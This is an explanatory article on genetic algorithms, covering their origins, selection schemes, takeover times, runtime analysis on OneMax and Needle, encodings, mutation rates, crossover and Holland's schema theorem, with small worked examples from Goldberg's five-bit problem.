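# Genetic algorithms: how selection and repeated variation improve designs, and why the results surprise their makers

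## What a genetic algorithm is and where it came from

A genetic algorithm is a search method modeled on biological evolution. A program keeps a collection of candidate designs, scores each one, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats the process with the copies. People use it when they can tell a good answer from a bad one but have no direct procedure for finding a good one. In *Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of the field, Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997) listed airline crew scheduling, the arrangement of fuel in nuclear reactors and aircraft design among the problems solved with this method or its close relatives. They acknowledged that the theory was incomplete: "We know that they work, but we do not know why."

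### The loop

The standard form, which Fogel (1994), in *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization*, sets out in much the same way, comes to six steps:

1. Start with a set of random designs.
2. Score every design.
3. Select parents by lot, with odds that favour high scores.
4. Vary them: splice pairs of parents together (crossover) and make occasional random changes (mutation).
5. Replace the old set with the offspring.
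6. Repeat from step 2 until some design is good enough or the computing time runs out.

The set of designs that the program holds at one time is the *population*, and one pass through steps 2 to 5 is a *generation*. The other basic terms draw on biology's distinction between inherited instructions and the creature that grows from them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an engineer who wants a legged robot to walk. The program might store each candidate as a string of numbers, its *genotype*. A rule called the *encoding* turns those numbers into settings for the robot's controller, and the robot walking under those settings is the *phenotype*. The *fitness function* scores the phenotype, in this case by the distance the robot covers before it falls.

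So variation changes the genotype, but selection depends only on the phenotype's fitness score. If the fitness function measures only distance, a robot that shuffles twenty metres on its knees outranks one that walks ten metres upright.

The equation for the loop is x[t+1] = s(v(x[t])), where x[t] is the population at generation t, v is random variation and s is selection. (The equation puts variation first and the list puts selection first, but they describe the same cycle from different starting points.) Neither operation needs a formula for the score, which can come from a simulation or a physical test, so the method suits problems that ordinary mathematical optimization can't solve.

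Fogel's illustration uses strings of 100 bits, where the score is the number of 1s. He started with 100 random strings, and the population converged rapidly on strings of all 1s. His plot covers about 120 generations, or about 12,000 scored strings. There are roughly 10^30 possible strings of that length.

### One generation by hand

David Goldberg's 1989 textbook, *Genetic Algorithms in Search, Optimization and Machine Learning*, has an example small enough to check on paper, and TJHSST's *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, a teaching page from an American high school, continues it for one more generation. The task is to find the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. The example is useful because readers already know the answer is 31 and can watch how the procedure, which does not use that knowledge, moves towards it.

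The genotype is a string of five bits that encodes a number x in binary, and the fitness function is x². The population is four random strings.

| String | x | Score x² | Share of total | Expected copies | Actual copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14% | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49% | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 6% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 31% | 1.23 | 1 |

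The scores add up to 1170, for an average of 293. The program chooses parents by spinning a roulette wheel four times, which is one of several selection schemes. Each string gets a slice of the wheel proportional to its score, so its expected number of copies is its score divided by the average. In this run the results were close to expected, with 11000 chosen twice and 01000 not chosen at all.

Next the program pairs the parents at random, picks a random cut point for each pair, and swaps the bits after that point. In TJHSST's *Worksheet on a Simulation of a Genetic Algorithm*, every pair crosses over, and each bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping. No bit flipped in this round.

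| Parents | Cut after bit | Offspring | x | Score x² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 01101 and 11000 | 4 | 01100 | 12 | 144 |
| | | 11001 | 25 | 625 |
| 11000 and 10011 | 2 | 11011 | 27 | 729 |
| | | 10000 | 16 | 256 |

The new total is 1754. The average has risen from 293 to 439 and the best score from 576 to 729.

Selection accounts for most of the rise in the average, since the four chosen parents already averaged about 421 before any crossing. But selection only copied existing strings, so the best parent was still 24. Crossover added just 18 points to the average and produced the 27 by joining the front of one decent string to the back of another. This took some luck, because only two of the four places where the program could have cut that pair give 27.

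In the following generation, the average climbs again, to 585, but the best score stays at 729. The only string with a 1 in its third position, 01100, scored poorly and left no offspring, so all four strings now have a 0 there. Crossover cannot restore the 1, so the population can reach 31 (11111) only through mutation. If all four strings became 11011, the necessary mutation would occur about once in 250 generations at Goldberg's mutation rate.

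### Origins

The idea is almost as old as the stored-program computer. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test of machine intelligence, suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. The first attempt could not be expected to succeed, so the experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, partly because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could often think of a change to fix it, rather than waiting for a random one. The scheme had no population and no crossover. Turing taught one such machine a few things,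 but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2014), in *Digital Genesis*, credit the first substantial experiments to Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematician who worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He began them in the spring of 1953 and reported on them in Italian in 1954. The report came out in English only in 2026, as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*. Barricelli's creatures were numbers in a row of squares. In the simplest version, which he describes in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*, a positive number m copies itself into the next row, m squares to the right, and a negative number does the same to the left. When two numbers land on one square, the program adds them and subtracts whatever was in the square above, and the result counts as a mutation.

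The numbers here reproduce, mutate and compete for space, and those that suit the environment displace the others. Barricelli pointed out that this produces nothing interesting, because the survivors are still single numbers however long the run. His remedy was symbiosis. He used rules that made numbers depend on one another to reproduce, so that groups evolved as units. A group of n elements, each with only two possible states, has 2^n possible states. A genetic algorithm gets this larger range of states without symbiosis, since its programmer starts with strings of many positions. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in a passage on the Institute for Advanced Study's page *Nils A. Barricelli*, recalled that parasitism and the splitting of species arose spontaneously in these runs, on a machine with four kilobytes of memory.

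Barricelli wanted to know whether Darwin's principle was sufficient, while Alex Fraser, at the Australian research organisation CSIRO, had a narrower question about heredity. In *Simulation of Genetic Systems by Automatic Digital Computers I. Introduction*, Fraser (1957) explained how to simulate reproduction and selection on a computer. He used the SILLIAC machine in Sydney to study linkage, the tendency of neighbouring genes to pass to offspring together. Fogel (2012) recounts in *A remembrance by David Fogel* that a long series of simulations followed. Although Fraser was not trying to design anything, his procedure was close enough to the later ones that Fogel's 1994 survey puts him first among the people who proposed what are now called genetic algorithms.

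Engineers came to the idea separately. In Germany in the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel wanted to improve physical objects such as nozzles, which they described as lists of real numbers. Their *evolution strategy* at first had one parent and one child. The experimenter added a small random amount to every number in the parent, compared the two designs, and kept the better one. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel wanted to create artificial intelligence, which he thought required the ability to predict one's surroundings. His *evolutionary programming* evolved finite state machines, simple devices that move between a fixed set of internal states as they read symbols and emit a symbol at each move. A machine scored well if its output matched the next symbol in a sequence. Mutation could change an output or a transition, add or delete a state, or change the starting state.

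John Holland's book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) gave the genetic algorithm its classic form. Holland favoured strings of bits and supported this choice with a mathematical argument now known as the schema theorem. He treated crossover as the main means of search and mutation as secondary. John Koza's *Genetic Programming* (1992) then applied the method to computer programs, representing them as trees so that crossover could swap a branch of one program for a branch of another.

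| Variant | What evolves | Main source of variation | Typical selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic algorithm | Bit strings | Crossover, with rare mutation | By lot, with odds that rise with score |
| Evolution strategy | Lists of real numbers | Random change to every number | Strictly the best survive |
| Evolutionary programming | Finite state machines, later real numbers | Mutation only | Most wins in random comparisons |
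| Genetic programming | Program trees | Crossover of branches | As in genetic algorithms |

"Evolutionary algorithm" is the common name for all of these. The groups worked in surprising isolation until the early 1990s and have borrowed freely from one another since. Researchers added crossover to evolution strategies, and many genetic algorithms stopped encoding solutions as bits. By 1997 Bäck and colleagues thought the old labels were sometimes misleading. A system's name is a poor guide to how it encodes, varies and selects solutions, which are the features that matter.

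### Breeding towards a score, and open competition

Lehman and colleagues compare using a fitness function to breeding horses. A breeder who wants speed or small size chooses which horses mate. Similarly, whoever writes a fitness function decides in advance what counts as better. If the goal is a robot that walks far, the program breeds the robots that walked farthest, since their offspring may walk farther still. Turing's experimenter was a breeder in this sense, as is nearly everyone who uses these methods for engineering.

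Barricelli did not give his numbers a target or score them. They either lasted or vanished. In later digital worlds such as Tierra and Avida, programs copy themselves and compete for processor time or memory. The only selection is that some programs get copied more than others. Researchers build such worlds mainly to study evolution, since a process without a goal is hard to apply to a practical problem such as designing an antenna.

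The distinction affects how to interpret a surprising result. If a robot evolves to do something absurd, its designer can check whether the fitness function expressed what the designer wanted. In an open world, the researcher has no such goal and can compare the behaviour only with their own expectations. Holland's own algorithm doesn't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. He offered it as a general model of adaptation, but most users of genetic algorithms have optimized functions with them. Kenneth De Jong, one of the field's leading researchers, published a 1993 paper titled "Genetic algorithms are NOT function optimizers".

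### Three meanings of "self-improving"

People often describe evolutionary search as self-improving, and the word can mean three quite different things.

The weakest meaning is that the designs get better from one generation to the next without anyone editing them by hand. For example, the average fitness of Goldberg's four strings rose from 293 to 439.

A stronger meaning is that the search improves its own settings as it runs. This would be useful because the best settings can change along the way. For a smooth bowl-shaped problem with n variables, Rechenberg found that progress is fastest when the typical size of a mutation, σ, is about 1.224 r/n, where r is the remaining distance to the optimum. With ten variables, the best σ is about 1.2 at a distance of 10 and about 0.012 at a distance of 0.1, so any fixed value is wrong for most of the search. Schwefel's answer, *self-adaptation*,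 was to let each design carry its own σ and pass it on to its offspring. In the simplest version, the algorithm first changes the σ a child inherits to σ′ = σ·exp(τN), where τ is a constant and N is a random number from the standard bell curve, and then uses σ′ to mutate the child's design. Only the designs are scored, but a lineage with a badly chosen σ tends to produce poor offspring and die out, which removes that σ from the population.

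This works often enough to be a standard part of evolution strategies, but it can fail. Frank Kursawe showed that, with an unsuitable form of crossover, a self-adapting strategy could move away from the optimum even on a simple bowl-shaped function of 100 variables. A person also still has to choose τ, which governs how fast σ can change.

The strongest meaning is that the process redesigns the system that makes the improvements: the encoding, the methods of variation and selection, and perhaps the fitness function. Some of this has happened in nature. Bäck and colleagues note that the machinery that turns genes into bodies itself evolved, whereas the corresponding encoding in evolutionary algorithms is usually fixed.

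The basic genetic algorithm improves itself only in the weakest of these ways. Turing had already asked how a learning machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe how it will behave whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules of operation stay the same. In Goldberg's example, the strings change, but the five-bit code, the squaring, the crossover procedure and the mutation rate of one in a thousand remain fixed no matter how many generations are run.

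## How selection and repetition add up to improvement

In Goldberg's four-string example, selection raised the average score but could not produce a string better than the best one already present. Random variation can produce better strings, though most random changes do harm. Alternating the two leads to improvement because each round of variation builds on earlier gains. Whether this works depends mainly on how reliably selection keeps good designs and whether the fitness function scores partly correct designs above completely wrong ones.

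### Four ways to choose parents

The roulette wheel in Goldberg's example is *proportional selection*, in which a design's expected number of copies is its score divided by the population's average score. The common alternatives use only the order of the scores, not their size.

In *linear ranking*, the program sorts the population and sets the expected number of copies of each design to c − 2(c − 1)r, where r = (i − ½)/N for the design ranked i in a population of N. The constant c lies between 1 and 2, and in a large population it almost exactly equals the expected number of copies of the best design. In *tournament selection*, the program draws k designs at random, copies the best of them, and repeats until it has enough parents. The design ranked i wins a tournament when all k draws rank i or worse but not all rank below i. Its expected number of copies is therefore N[(1 − (i−1)/N)^k −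 (1 − i/N)^k], which is slightly less than k for the best design. *Truncation selection* keeps the best μ designs and discards the rest, so the expected number of copies of each survivor is N/μ.

Here are the expected copies for Goldberg's four numbers, whose scores are their squares.

| Scheme | 24 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 1.97 | 1.23 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Proportional, with 1000 added to every score | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
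| Linear ranking, c = 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Tournament, k = 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Truncation, best half | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 1000 to every score leaves the best answer at 31 and the gaps between scores unchanged, but under proportional selection the best string loses most of its advantage. The same thing happens in ordinary runs without any added constant. Once a population contains only 30s and 31s, the scores are 900 and 961, and a 31 can expect at most 1.07 copies. So proportional selection weakens as the scores bunch together, just when stronger selection would help separate the designs. The other schemes give the same number of copies however close the scores are.

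The rows for ranking and tournaments are identical because the two schemes agree in expectation for any population, as Goldberg and Deb proved in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. They thought the best argument for tournaments might be that they are easy to run on many processors at once, since each tournament needs only k scores and no sorted list. Tournaments have also done well against newer methods such as *lexicase selection*, which filters candidates through the individual test cases in random order instead of using a total score. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) compared a version of lexicase with tournaments on fitting formulas to data. When both used only a sample of the test cases in each generation, they performed about equally well, and tournaments took around 40% less time. Lexicase still seems to do better on program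 synthesis.

### How fast the best design takes over

*Selection pressure* is how strongly reproduction favours higher-scoring designs. One measure of it is the *takeover time*, the number of generations a single copy of the best design needs to fill the population with its copies when there is selection but no mutation or crossover. Günter Rudolph credits this idea to Goldberg and Deb.

For tournaments the calculation is short. Let Q be the share of the population that is not yet a copy of the best design. A tournament picks a winner from this share only if all k contestants belong to it, which happens with probability Q^k. The share is therefore Q^k in the next generation, and after t generations it is the starting share raised to the power k^t. It starts at 1 − 1/N, and Goldberg and Deb stop the clock when one inferior design is left, at 1/N. Solving for t gives

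t ≈ (ln N + ln ln N) / ln k.

With N = 100 and k = 2, this is (4.61 + 1.53)/0.69, or about nine generations. Tournaments of four halve the time. Under proportional selection with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula is roughly N ln N − 1, or about 460 generations for the same population. Most of that time is spent displacing designs that are almost as good as the best.

A short takeover time isn't always good, because the best design in the population may be mediocre. Once its copies have filled every place, selection has no differences to act on and only mutation can supply anything new. Goldberg and Deb studied Genitor, a program that breeds one child at a time and always discards the worst member of the population. They estimated that the best design's share could grow more than sevenfold per generation, and suspected that this was why Genitor's creator had used very large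 populations, or several separate ones. Most users choose moderate selection pressure. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026), for example, reports tournaments of three in a population of 40. That gives the best molecule about a 7% chance of winning any one tournament, compared with a 2.5% chance of being picked if the program chose parents at random.

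These formulas describe averages, and a single run can differ from them by chance. With N = 100 and k = 2, the 100 tournaments involve 200 random draws, and the probability that none of them picks the single best design is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Biologists call this kind of accident genetic drift. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) study it in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* and propose two new measures of how much drift each selection scheme produces.

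*Elitism* removes the risk by copying the best design or designs unchanged into the next generation. In the field's notation, a (μ + λ) algorithm picks its μ survivors from the μ parents and λ children together, so it cannot lose its best design, while a (μ, λ) algorithm picks them from the children alone. But according to *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026), which describes a widely used family of evolution strategies, researchers working with real-valued designs generally prefer not to use elitism, because discarding the parents makes the search explore more widely.

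### Why partial success matters

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the best-known demonstration of cumulative selection in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Each of its 28 characters could be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. A computer that had guessed ten million strings a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^24 of them.

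Dawkins's program started from a random string, made many copies with occasional errors, chose the copy that most resembled the target, and copied that one in turn. In the run he printed, the string was METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL by generation 30 and reached the target in generation 43.

A blind guess has to get all 28 characters right at once, so the odds against each character multiply. If the program can keep one correct character while it looks for the next, the waiting times add instead. An even cruder procedure sets one randomly chosen position to a random character and keeps the result unless it is worse. When s characters are wrong, the chance of correcting one is s/28 × 1/27, so the average wait is 756/s tries. Adding these waits for every s from 28 down to 1 gives about 3,000 tries.

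Dawkins warned that the program is misleading as a model of nature because it scores every string by its resemblance to a distant goal, and "Life isn't like that." Natural selection favors whatever helps an organism survive and reproduce now. The program is more like selective breeding, though an unusual case, because the exact answer is known from the start. It still shows that accumulating small gains can make an astronomically large set of possibilities manageable.

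### The simplest algorithm, worked exactly

Mathematicians have turned this demonstration into a theorem. They strip the method down to one parent and one child, which gives the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm:

1. Start with a random string of n bits.
2. Make a child by flipping each bit of the parent independently with probability 1/n.
3. If the child scores at least as well as the parent, it becomes the new parent.
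4. Go back to step 2.

On average one bit flips per child, though in more than a third of rounds none does. The standard test problem, OneMax, scores a string by its number of 1s. The all-ones target is chosen for convenience. *When Switching Algorithms Helps* (2026) explains that the algorithm behaves exactly the same way on a general version, where the score counts matches with a hidden string, because it treats 0s and 1s alike.

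Researchers measure the computation a run needs in evaluations, the number of strings the program scores, because scoring usually takes the most computing time. Lehre and Oliveto (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, bound this number by analyzing how long the algorithm stays at each score before finding a better one.

Suppose the parent has i ones and n − i zeros. One way to improve is to flip one zero and no other bit. For any particular zero, the probability of this is (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n−1). The second factor, the chance that the other n − 1 bits stay unchanged, is at least 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718. Flipping any of the n − i zeros works, so the chance of improving in one round is at least (n − i)/(en), and the average wait for an improvement is at most en/(n − i) rounds.

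The parent never gets worse, so the algorithm leaves each score at most once. The total expected time is therefore at most the sum of all the waits:

en(1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/2 + 1) ≤ en(ln n + 1).

For n = 100, the sum is about 1,410 evaluations, and its leading term, e·n·ln n, is about 1,250. Both are a little high, because a random string already has about 50 ones and a mutation sometimes adds two ones at once. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, calculated the average almost exactly. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives this average as e·n·ln n − 1.8925n + (e/2)·ln n + 0.5978, or about 1,070 evaluations for 100 bits, compared with 2^100 possible strings.

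Improvements take longer to find as fewer zeros remain. With 50 zeros left, the next improvement takes at most about five evaluations on average, while the last zero takes about 270. The final ten zeros account for nearly three-quarters of the run. More elaborate selection cannot shorten the run much. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves that, for long strings, no algorithm that relies only on mutation at this rate can beat e·n·ln n evaluations by more than lower-order terms, whatever its population.

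### When good designs slip away

The derivation assumed that a worse string never replaces the parent. Without that guarantee, the same mutation rate can make the search fail. The probability that a copy has no mutations is about 1/e, or 37%. If the best string has fewer than e ≈ 2.72 children on average, it leaves less than one intact copy of itself per generation, and mutation destroys good strings faster than selection multiplies them.

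Truncation to the best half gives each survivor two children, which is too few. Doerr (2020), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift*, calculated that an algorithm of this kind, without elitism, needs more than 13 million evaluations on average to find the optimum of any 500-bit function with a single optimum, whatever the population size. The (1+1) algorithm solves OneMax at that length in about 7,500. The best design in a two-way tournament also has just under two children on average, so tournament selection has the same problem. The nine-generation takeover was possible only because the calculation left out mutation.

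Stronger selection solves the problem. Lehre and Oliveto show that a non-elitist algorithm is efficient on OneMax if each survivor has somewhat more than e (about 2.72) children and the population is not too small. Keeping the best quarter is enough, since each survivor then has four children on average. Dawkins's program relies on the same effect. It always discards the parent, but it makes enough copies that usually at least one has no errors. For a single parent and 100 bits, the threshold that Doerr quotes from earlier work is about ten children. With ten, the chance that all of them carry a mutation is about 1%.

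Proportional selection fails this test on OneMax and related problems because scores bunch together. Random strings are about half 1s, and Dang, Eremeev and Lehre (2019), in *Runtime Analysis of Fitness-Proportionate Selection on Linear Functions*, show that a large population's average score almost never falls much below half the maximum. Even a perfect string therefore scores only about twice the average and gets about two copies on average, so the running time grows exponentially with n. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) recounts that the (1+1) algorithm fails in the same way if the child replaces the parent with a probability equal to its share of their combined score. Under that rule, a child with 98 ones replaces a parent with 99 almost half the time.

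Dang and colleagues also give two fixes. One is to lower the mutation rate to about 1/n², so that nearly every copy is exact, and use a large enough population. The other is to rescale the scores exponentially so that each additional 1 multiplies a string's score by slightly more than e. They point out that proportional selection has nevertheless long produced competitive results on practical problems. The theorems apply to plain scores, a standard mutation rate and no crossover, and changing any of these can change the outcome.

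### Whether a larger population helps

A single parent can solve the 100-bit OneMax problem in about 1,070 evaluations, whereas Fogel's run on the same problem, with a population of 100, ran for about 12,000. This raises the question of what a population is for.

Recent theory suggests that on easy problems, keeping a population mostly slows the search. Lengler and Ravi (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model*, studied an algorithm that mutates a randomly chosen parent from a population of μ designs, then drops the worst of the resulting μ + 1. In their model, each mutation changes fitness by a random amount, usually for the worse, and the odds stay the same however far the search has come. They proved that progress per evaluation falls roughly as (ln μ)/μ until the population becomes very large, and more steeply after that. In their simulations it closely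 followed (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/μ)/μ, so a population of 100 advances about a twentieth as fast as a single parent.

That holds when the scores are exact. When the simulations added random error to each score, the single parent did very badly, and its growth rate was several orders of magnitude lower at the highest noise level. This is probably because a design that gets one high score by luck keeps its place against children that are better. With noise, the best population size was greater than one, and it rose as the noise increased. Lengler and Ravi have not yet proved this part, and they leave open whether the advantage would last over very long runs. Since most practical fitness functions involve some noise, the simulations are probably a better guide to practice than the theorem.

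A population may also help when the search risks settling too early. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026) cites a way of choosing parents that slows a mutation-only algorithm on OneMax from order n log n + μn to order μn log n, but is very good at avoiding premature convergence to local optima, which are designs that no small change improves. Some problems also need a population because their answer is a set of designs. One benchmark has two opposed goals, as many 1s as possible and as many 0s as possible, and the aim is to find all n + 1 trade-offs. *Improved Runtime Guarantees for the SPEA2 Multi-Objective Optimizer* (2025) proves a bound of order n² log n evaluations for this problem. The bound holds for any population large enough to contain all the trade-offs and no larger than order n log n, so extra members within that range do not worsen the guarantee.

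### A needle in a haystack

Needle has the same target as OneMax, the string of all 1s, but it scores that string 1 and every other string 0. A string with 99 ones scores the same as a string with none, so selection can't favor either. The (1+1) algorithm therefore accepts every child and moves among strings at random.

A cleverer search would not help. Every evaluation returns 0 until the search finds the target, and each 0 rules out one string but gives no other information. If the target is equally likely to be any string, even a method that never repeats a guess has to try half the strings on average. For 100 bits, that is about 6 × 10^29 evaluations, which would take some 20 trillion years at a billion per second. This is a small instance of the No Free Lunch theorems, discussed later. A version of the weasel program that accepted only the complete phrase would have the same problem.

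Many problems fall between these extremes. Suppose the score rises with each 1 until m zeros remain, and then gives no credit until all m have flipped together. The chance of that in a single round is about 1/(e·n^m), so the expected wait is about e·n^m evaluations. For n = 100:

| Bits that must change together | Expected evaluations for that step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 270 |
| 2 | 27,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 million |
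| 5 | 27 billion |

OneMax differs from Needle in that small changes can produce small gains in score. For the search to keep improving, mutation must have a reasonable chance, from any point the search reaches, of producing a change that raises the score. The two functions have the same optimum, so whether this condition holds depends as much on how someone wrote the fitness function as on what they were looking for.

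The condition does not guarantee speed. Hwang and colleagues mention "long path" problems, in which an improving step is always available but the route to the optimum can be exponentially long. They also mention functions on which the (1+1) algorithm needs about n^n evaluations, far more than the 2^n it would take to check every string. This can happen when the score rewards steps that lead away from the optimum.

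A problem that one algorithm fails on may still be solvable by another. Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, gave language models the definitions of several problem classes and had them design search algorithms, with computer-checkable proofs of their running times. On a problem called CycleUncover, where the (1+1) algorithm takes exponential time, one of the resulting algorithms needs only about n² evaluations. It uses the same scores as the (1+1) algorithm but chooses differently which strings to try next.

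## Where new designs come from: encoding, mutation and crossover

OneMax is easy for mutation because flipping one bit always changes the score by one. Few real problems are so predictable. A person has to choose how a genotype describes a design, and that choice determines which designs a single mutation can reach and which features a child can inherit together.

### Which designs are neighbours

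Goldberg's five-bit code shows how an encoding can create an obstacle. The numbers 15 and 16 are adjacent, but their codes, 01111 and 10000, differ in all five positions. Suppose the score is highest at 16 and falls steadily on both sides. From 15, one flip leads to 7, 11, 13, 14 or 31, all farther from 16 than 15 is. So 15 is a local optimum, even though the function has only one peak. A *Gray code*, in which consecutive numbers always differ in one bit, removes this obstacle. In the usual version, 15 is 01000 and 16 is 11000. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) notes that Gray codes can greatly improve results on some numerical problems.

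The number of patterns a bit string can take is always a power of two, which may not match the number of values a setting needs. *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) gives the example of a setting with 1,200 possible values. Ten bits give only 1,024 patterns, and eleven give 2,048, which leaves 848 unused. The programmer can give the spare patterns the worst possible score or let some values have two patterns.

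A list of real numbers, as in evolution strategies, avoids both problems, because genotypes that are close together describe similar settings. Crossover can take each number from one parent or the other, or average them. Parents (2, 8) and (4, 6) could produce (2, 6) by the first method and (3, 7) by averaging.

In program trees, the effect of a mutation depends heavily on which part of the tree it changes. In the program x·x + 3, changing the 3 to a 4 raises every output by one, but changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign makes the program triple x·x instead of adding 3 to it. Crossover between trees can also change their size, and trees tend to grow over a run, a problem called bloat.

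All these encodings describe each part of a design separately. A growth rule instead describes how to build the parts, and can reuse instructions. Suppose a table's genotype lists four leg lengths. Making the table taller takes four matching mutations, and the table wobbles until the last one has occurred. If the genotype instead contains one leg length and an instruction to make four legs, a single mutation raises the whole table. A rule that replaces every branch tip with a fork turns one tip into 1,024 in ten steps, and one change to its angle alters every fork. But such an encoding makes it hard to change one part alone, for instance to fit the table to a sloping floor. Growth rules suit designs with repeated parts, so anyone who uses them is assuming that good designs have such parts.

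### How much to mutate

The usual mutation rate is an average of one flip per child, as in the (1+1) algorithm. The last step of OneMax, when only one of the n bits is wrong, shows why. If a child has c flips on average, the chance of flipping only the wrong bit is (c/n)(1 − c/n)^(n−1), which is largest when c = 1. The table gives the results for 100 bits, both for this step and for a harder one in which three particular bits must change together.

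| Average flips per child | Children that are exact copies | Evaluations to fix one last bit | Evaluations to fix three bits at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1,100 | 1.1 billion |
| 1 | 37% | 270 | 2.7 million |
| 3 | 5% | 680 | 710,000 |
| 10 | 0.003% | 340,000 | 27 million |

If the mutation rate is too low, most children are copies of the parent, and scoring them wastes evaluations. If it is too high, nearly every child that gains the missing bit loses others that were already right. Too high a rate is much worse here, because the last step takes over a thousand times as long at ten times the usual rate, but only four times as long at a tenth of it. Without elitism, a high rate also makes good strings harder to keep. The best string needs about 2.7 children to persist at the usual rate, but e^c children when each child has c flips on average, or about 20 at three flips.

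The last column shows that one flip is not always best. If m bits must change together, the best average is m flips, but a user rarely knows m in advance. One solution is *heavy-tailed mutation*, which draws a new mutation rate for each child, usually a low one but occasionally a high one. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (Lengler and Offermann, 2025) lists it among the few ideas that have passed from theory into practical use. Another solution is self-adaptation, which lets the rate evolve with the design.

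Published mutation rates are not always comparable, because "mutation" has two meanings. Whitley explains that some programs flip the chosen bit, while others replace it with a random one, which changes it only half the time. In Holland's tradition the rate is usually below 1% per bit, and mutation serves mainly to restore values the population has lost, such as the missing third bit in Goldberg's example.

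### Two ways to cross a pair

The two parents below differ in positions 2, 5, 6 and 7.

| | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Parent A | 11010011 |
| Parent B | 10011101 |
| One-point crossover, cut after bit 5 | 11010101 and 10011011 |
| Uniform crossover, bits from A, A, B, A, B, A, B, B | 11011001 |

*One-point crossover*, the method in Goldberg's example, makes a single random cut. *Uniform crossover* tosses a coin at every position to decide which parent supplies the bit. Neither can change a position where the parents agree, so crossing two identical parents only copies them. From this pair, uniform crossover can produce 14 new strings, while one-point crossover can produce only six, which do not include the uniform child in the table.

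One-point crossover makes up for its smaller range by usually keeping neighbouring bits together. Whitley points out that in a 12-bit string, it separates two adjacent bits with probability 1/11 but always separates the first bit from the last. In a 64-bit string, the cut falls inside a given group of eight adjacent bits only 11% of the time. Under uniform crossover, the chance that all eight bits come from the same parent is 1 in 128, wherever they are in the string. The order of the bits therefore matters with one-point crossover, and a good encoding puts settings that work together next to each other.

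### The schema theorem

Holland's schema theorem expresses this concern about separating bits as a formula. A *schema* is a pattern of 0s, 1s and asterisks, where an asterisk matches either value. In Goldberg's code, `1****` matches every number from 16 to 31. The version below follows White's *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014). It includes mutation and assumes proportional selection and one-point crossover.

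E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · [f(H, t) / F(t)] · [1 − p·d(H)/(L − 1)] · (1 − q)^o(H)

The symbols have these meanings:

- H is the schema, and m(H, t) is the number of strings in generation t that match it. E stands for the expected value.
- f(H, t) is the average score of those matching strings, and F(t) is the average score of the whole population.
- L is the length of the strings, and d(H), the *defining length*, is the distance between the first and last fixed positions in H.
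- o(H), the *order*, is the number of fixed positions.
- p is the probability that a pair of parents crosses over, and q is the probability that any one bit flips.

The ratio of scores measures the effect of selection. The next factor is the chance that crossover does not cut between the outermost fixed positions, and the last is the chance that mutation changes none of the fixed positions.

In Goldberg's first generation, two strings match `1****`. They score 576 and 361, an average of 468.5, compared with 292.5 for the whole population. The schema has defining length 0 and order 1, so with p = 1 and q = 0.001 the bound is 2 × 1.602 × 1 × 0.999, or 3.20. The results for two other schemata follow.

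| Schema | Matches now | Average score | Defining length | Lower bound on expected matches | Actual matches next generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `1****` | 2 | 468.5 | 0 | 3.20 | 3 |
| `10***` | 1 | 361 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| `1***0` | 1 | 576 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The first row falls short of its bound because the theorem concerns the average over many runs, and this is one run. In the last row, every possible cut falls between the schema's two fixed positions, so the formula treats the schema as lost. But the string 10000 in the next generation still matches it, because both of its parents began with 1 and the cut did no harm. Whitley's derivation shows that the theorem is an inequality because it counts every such cut as a loss and leaves out any matches that crossover creates.

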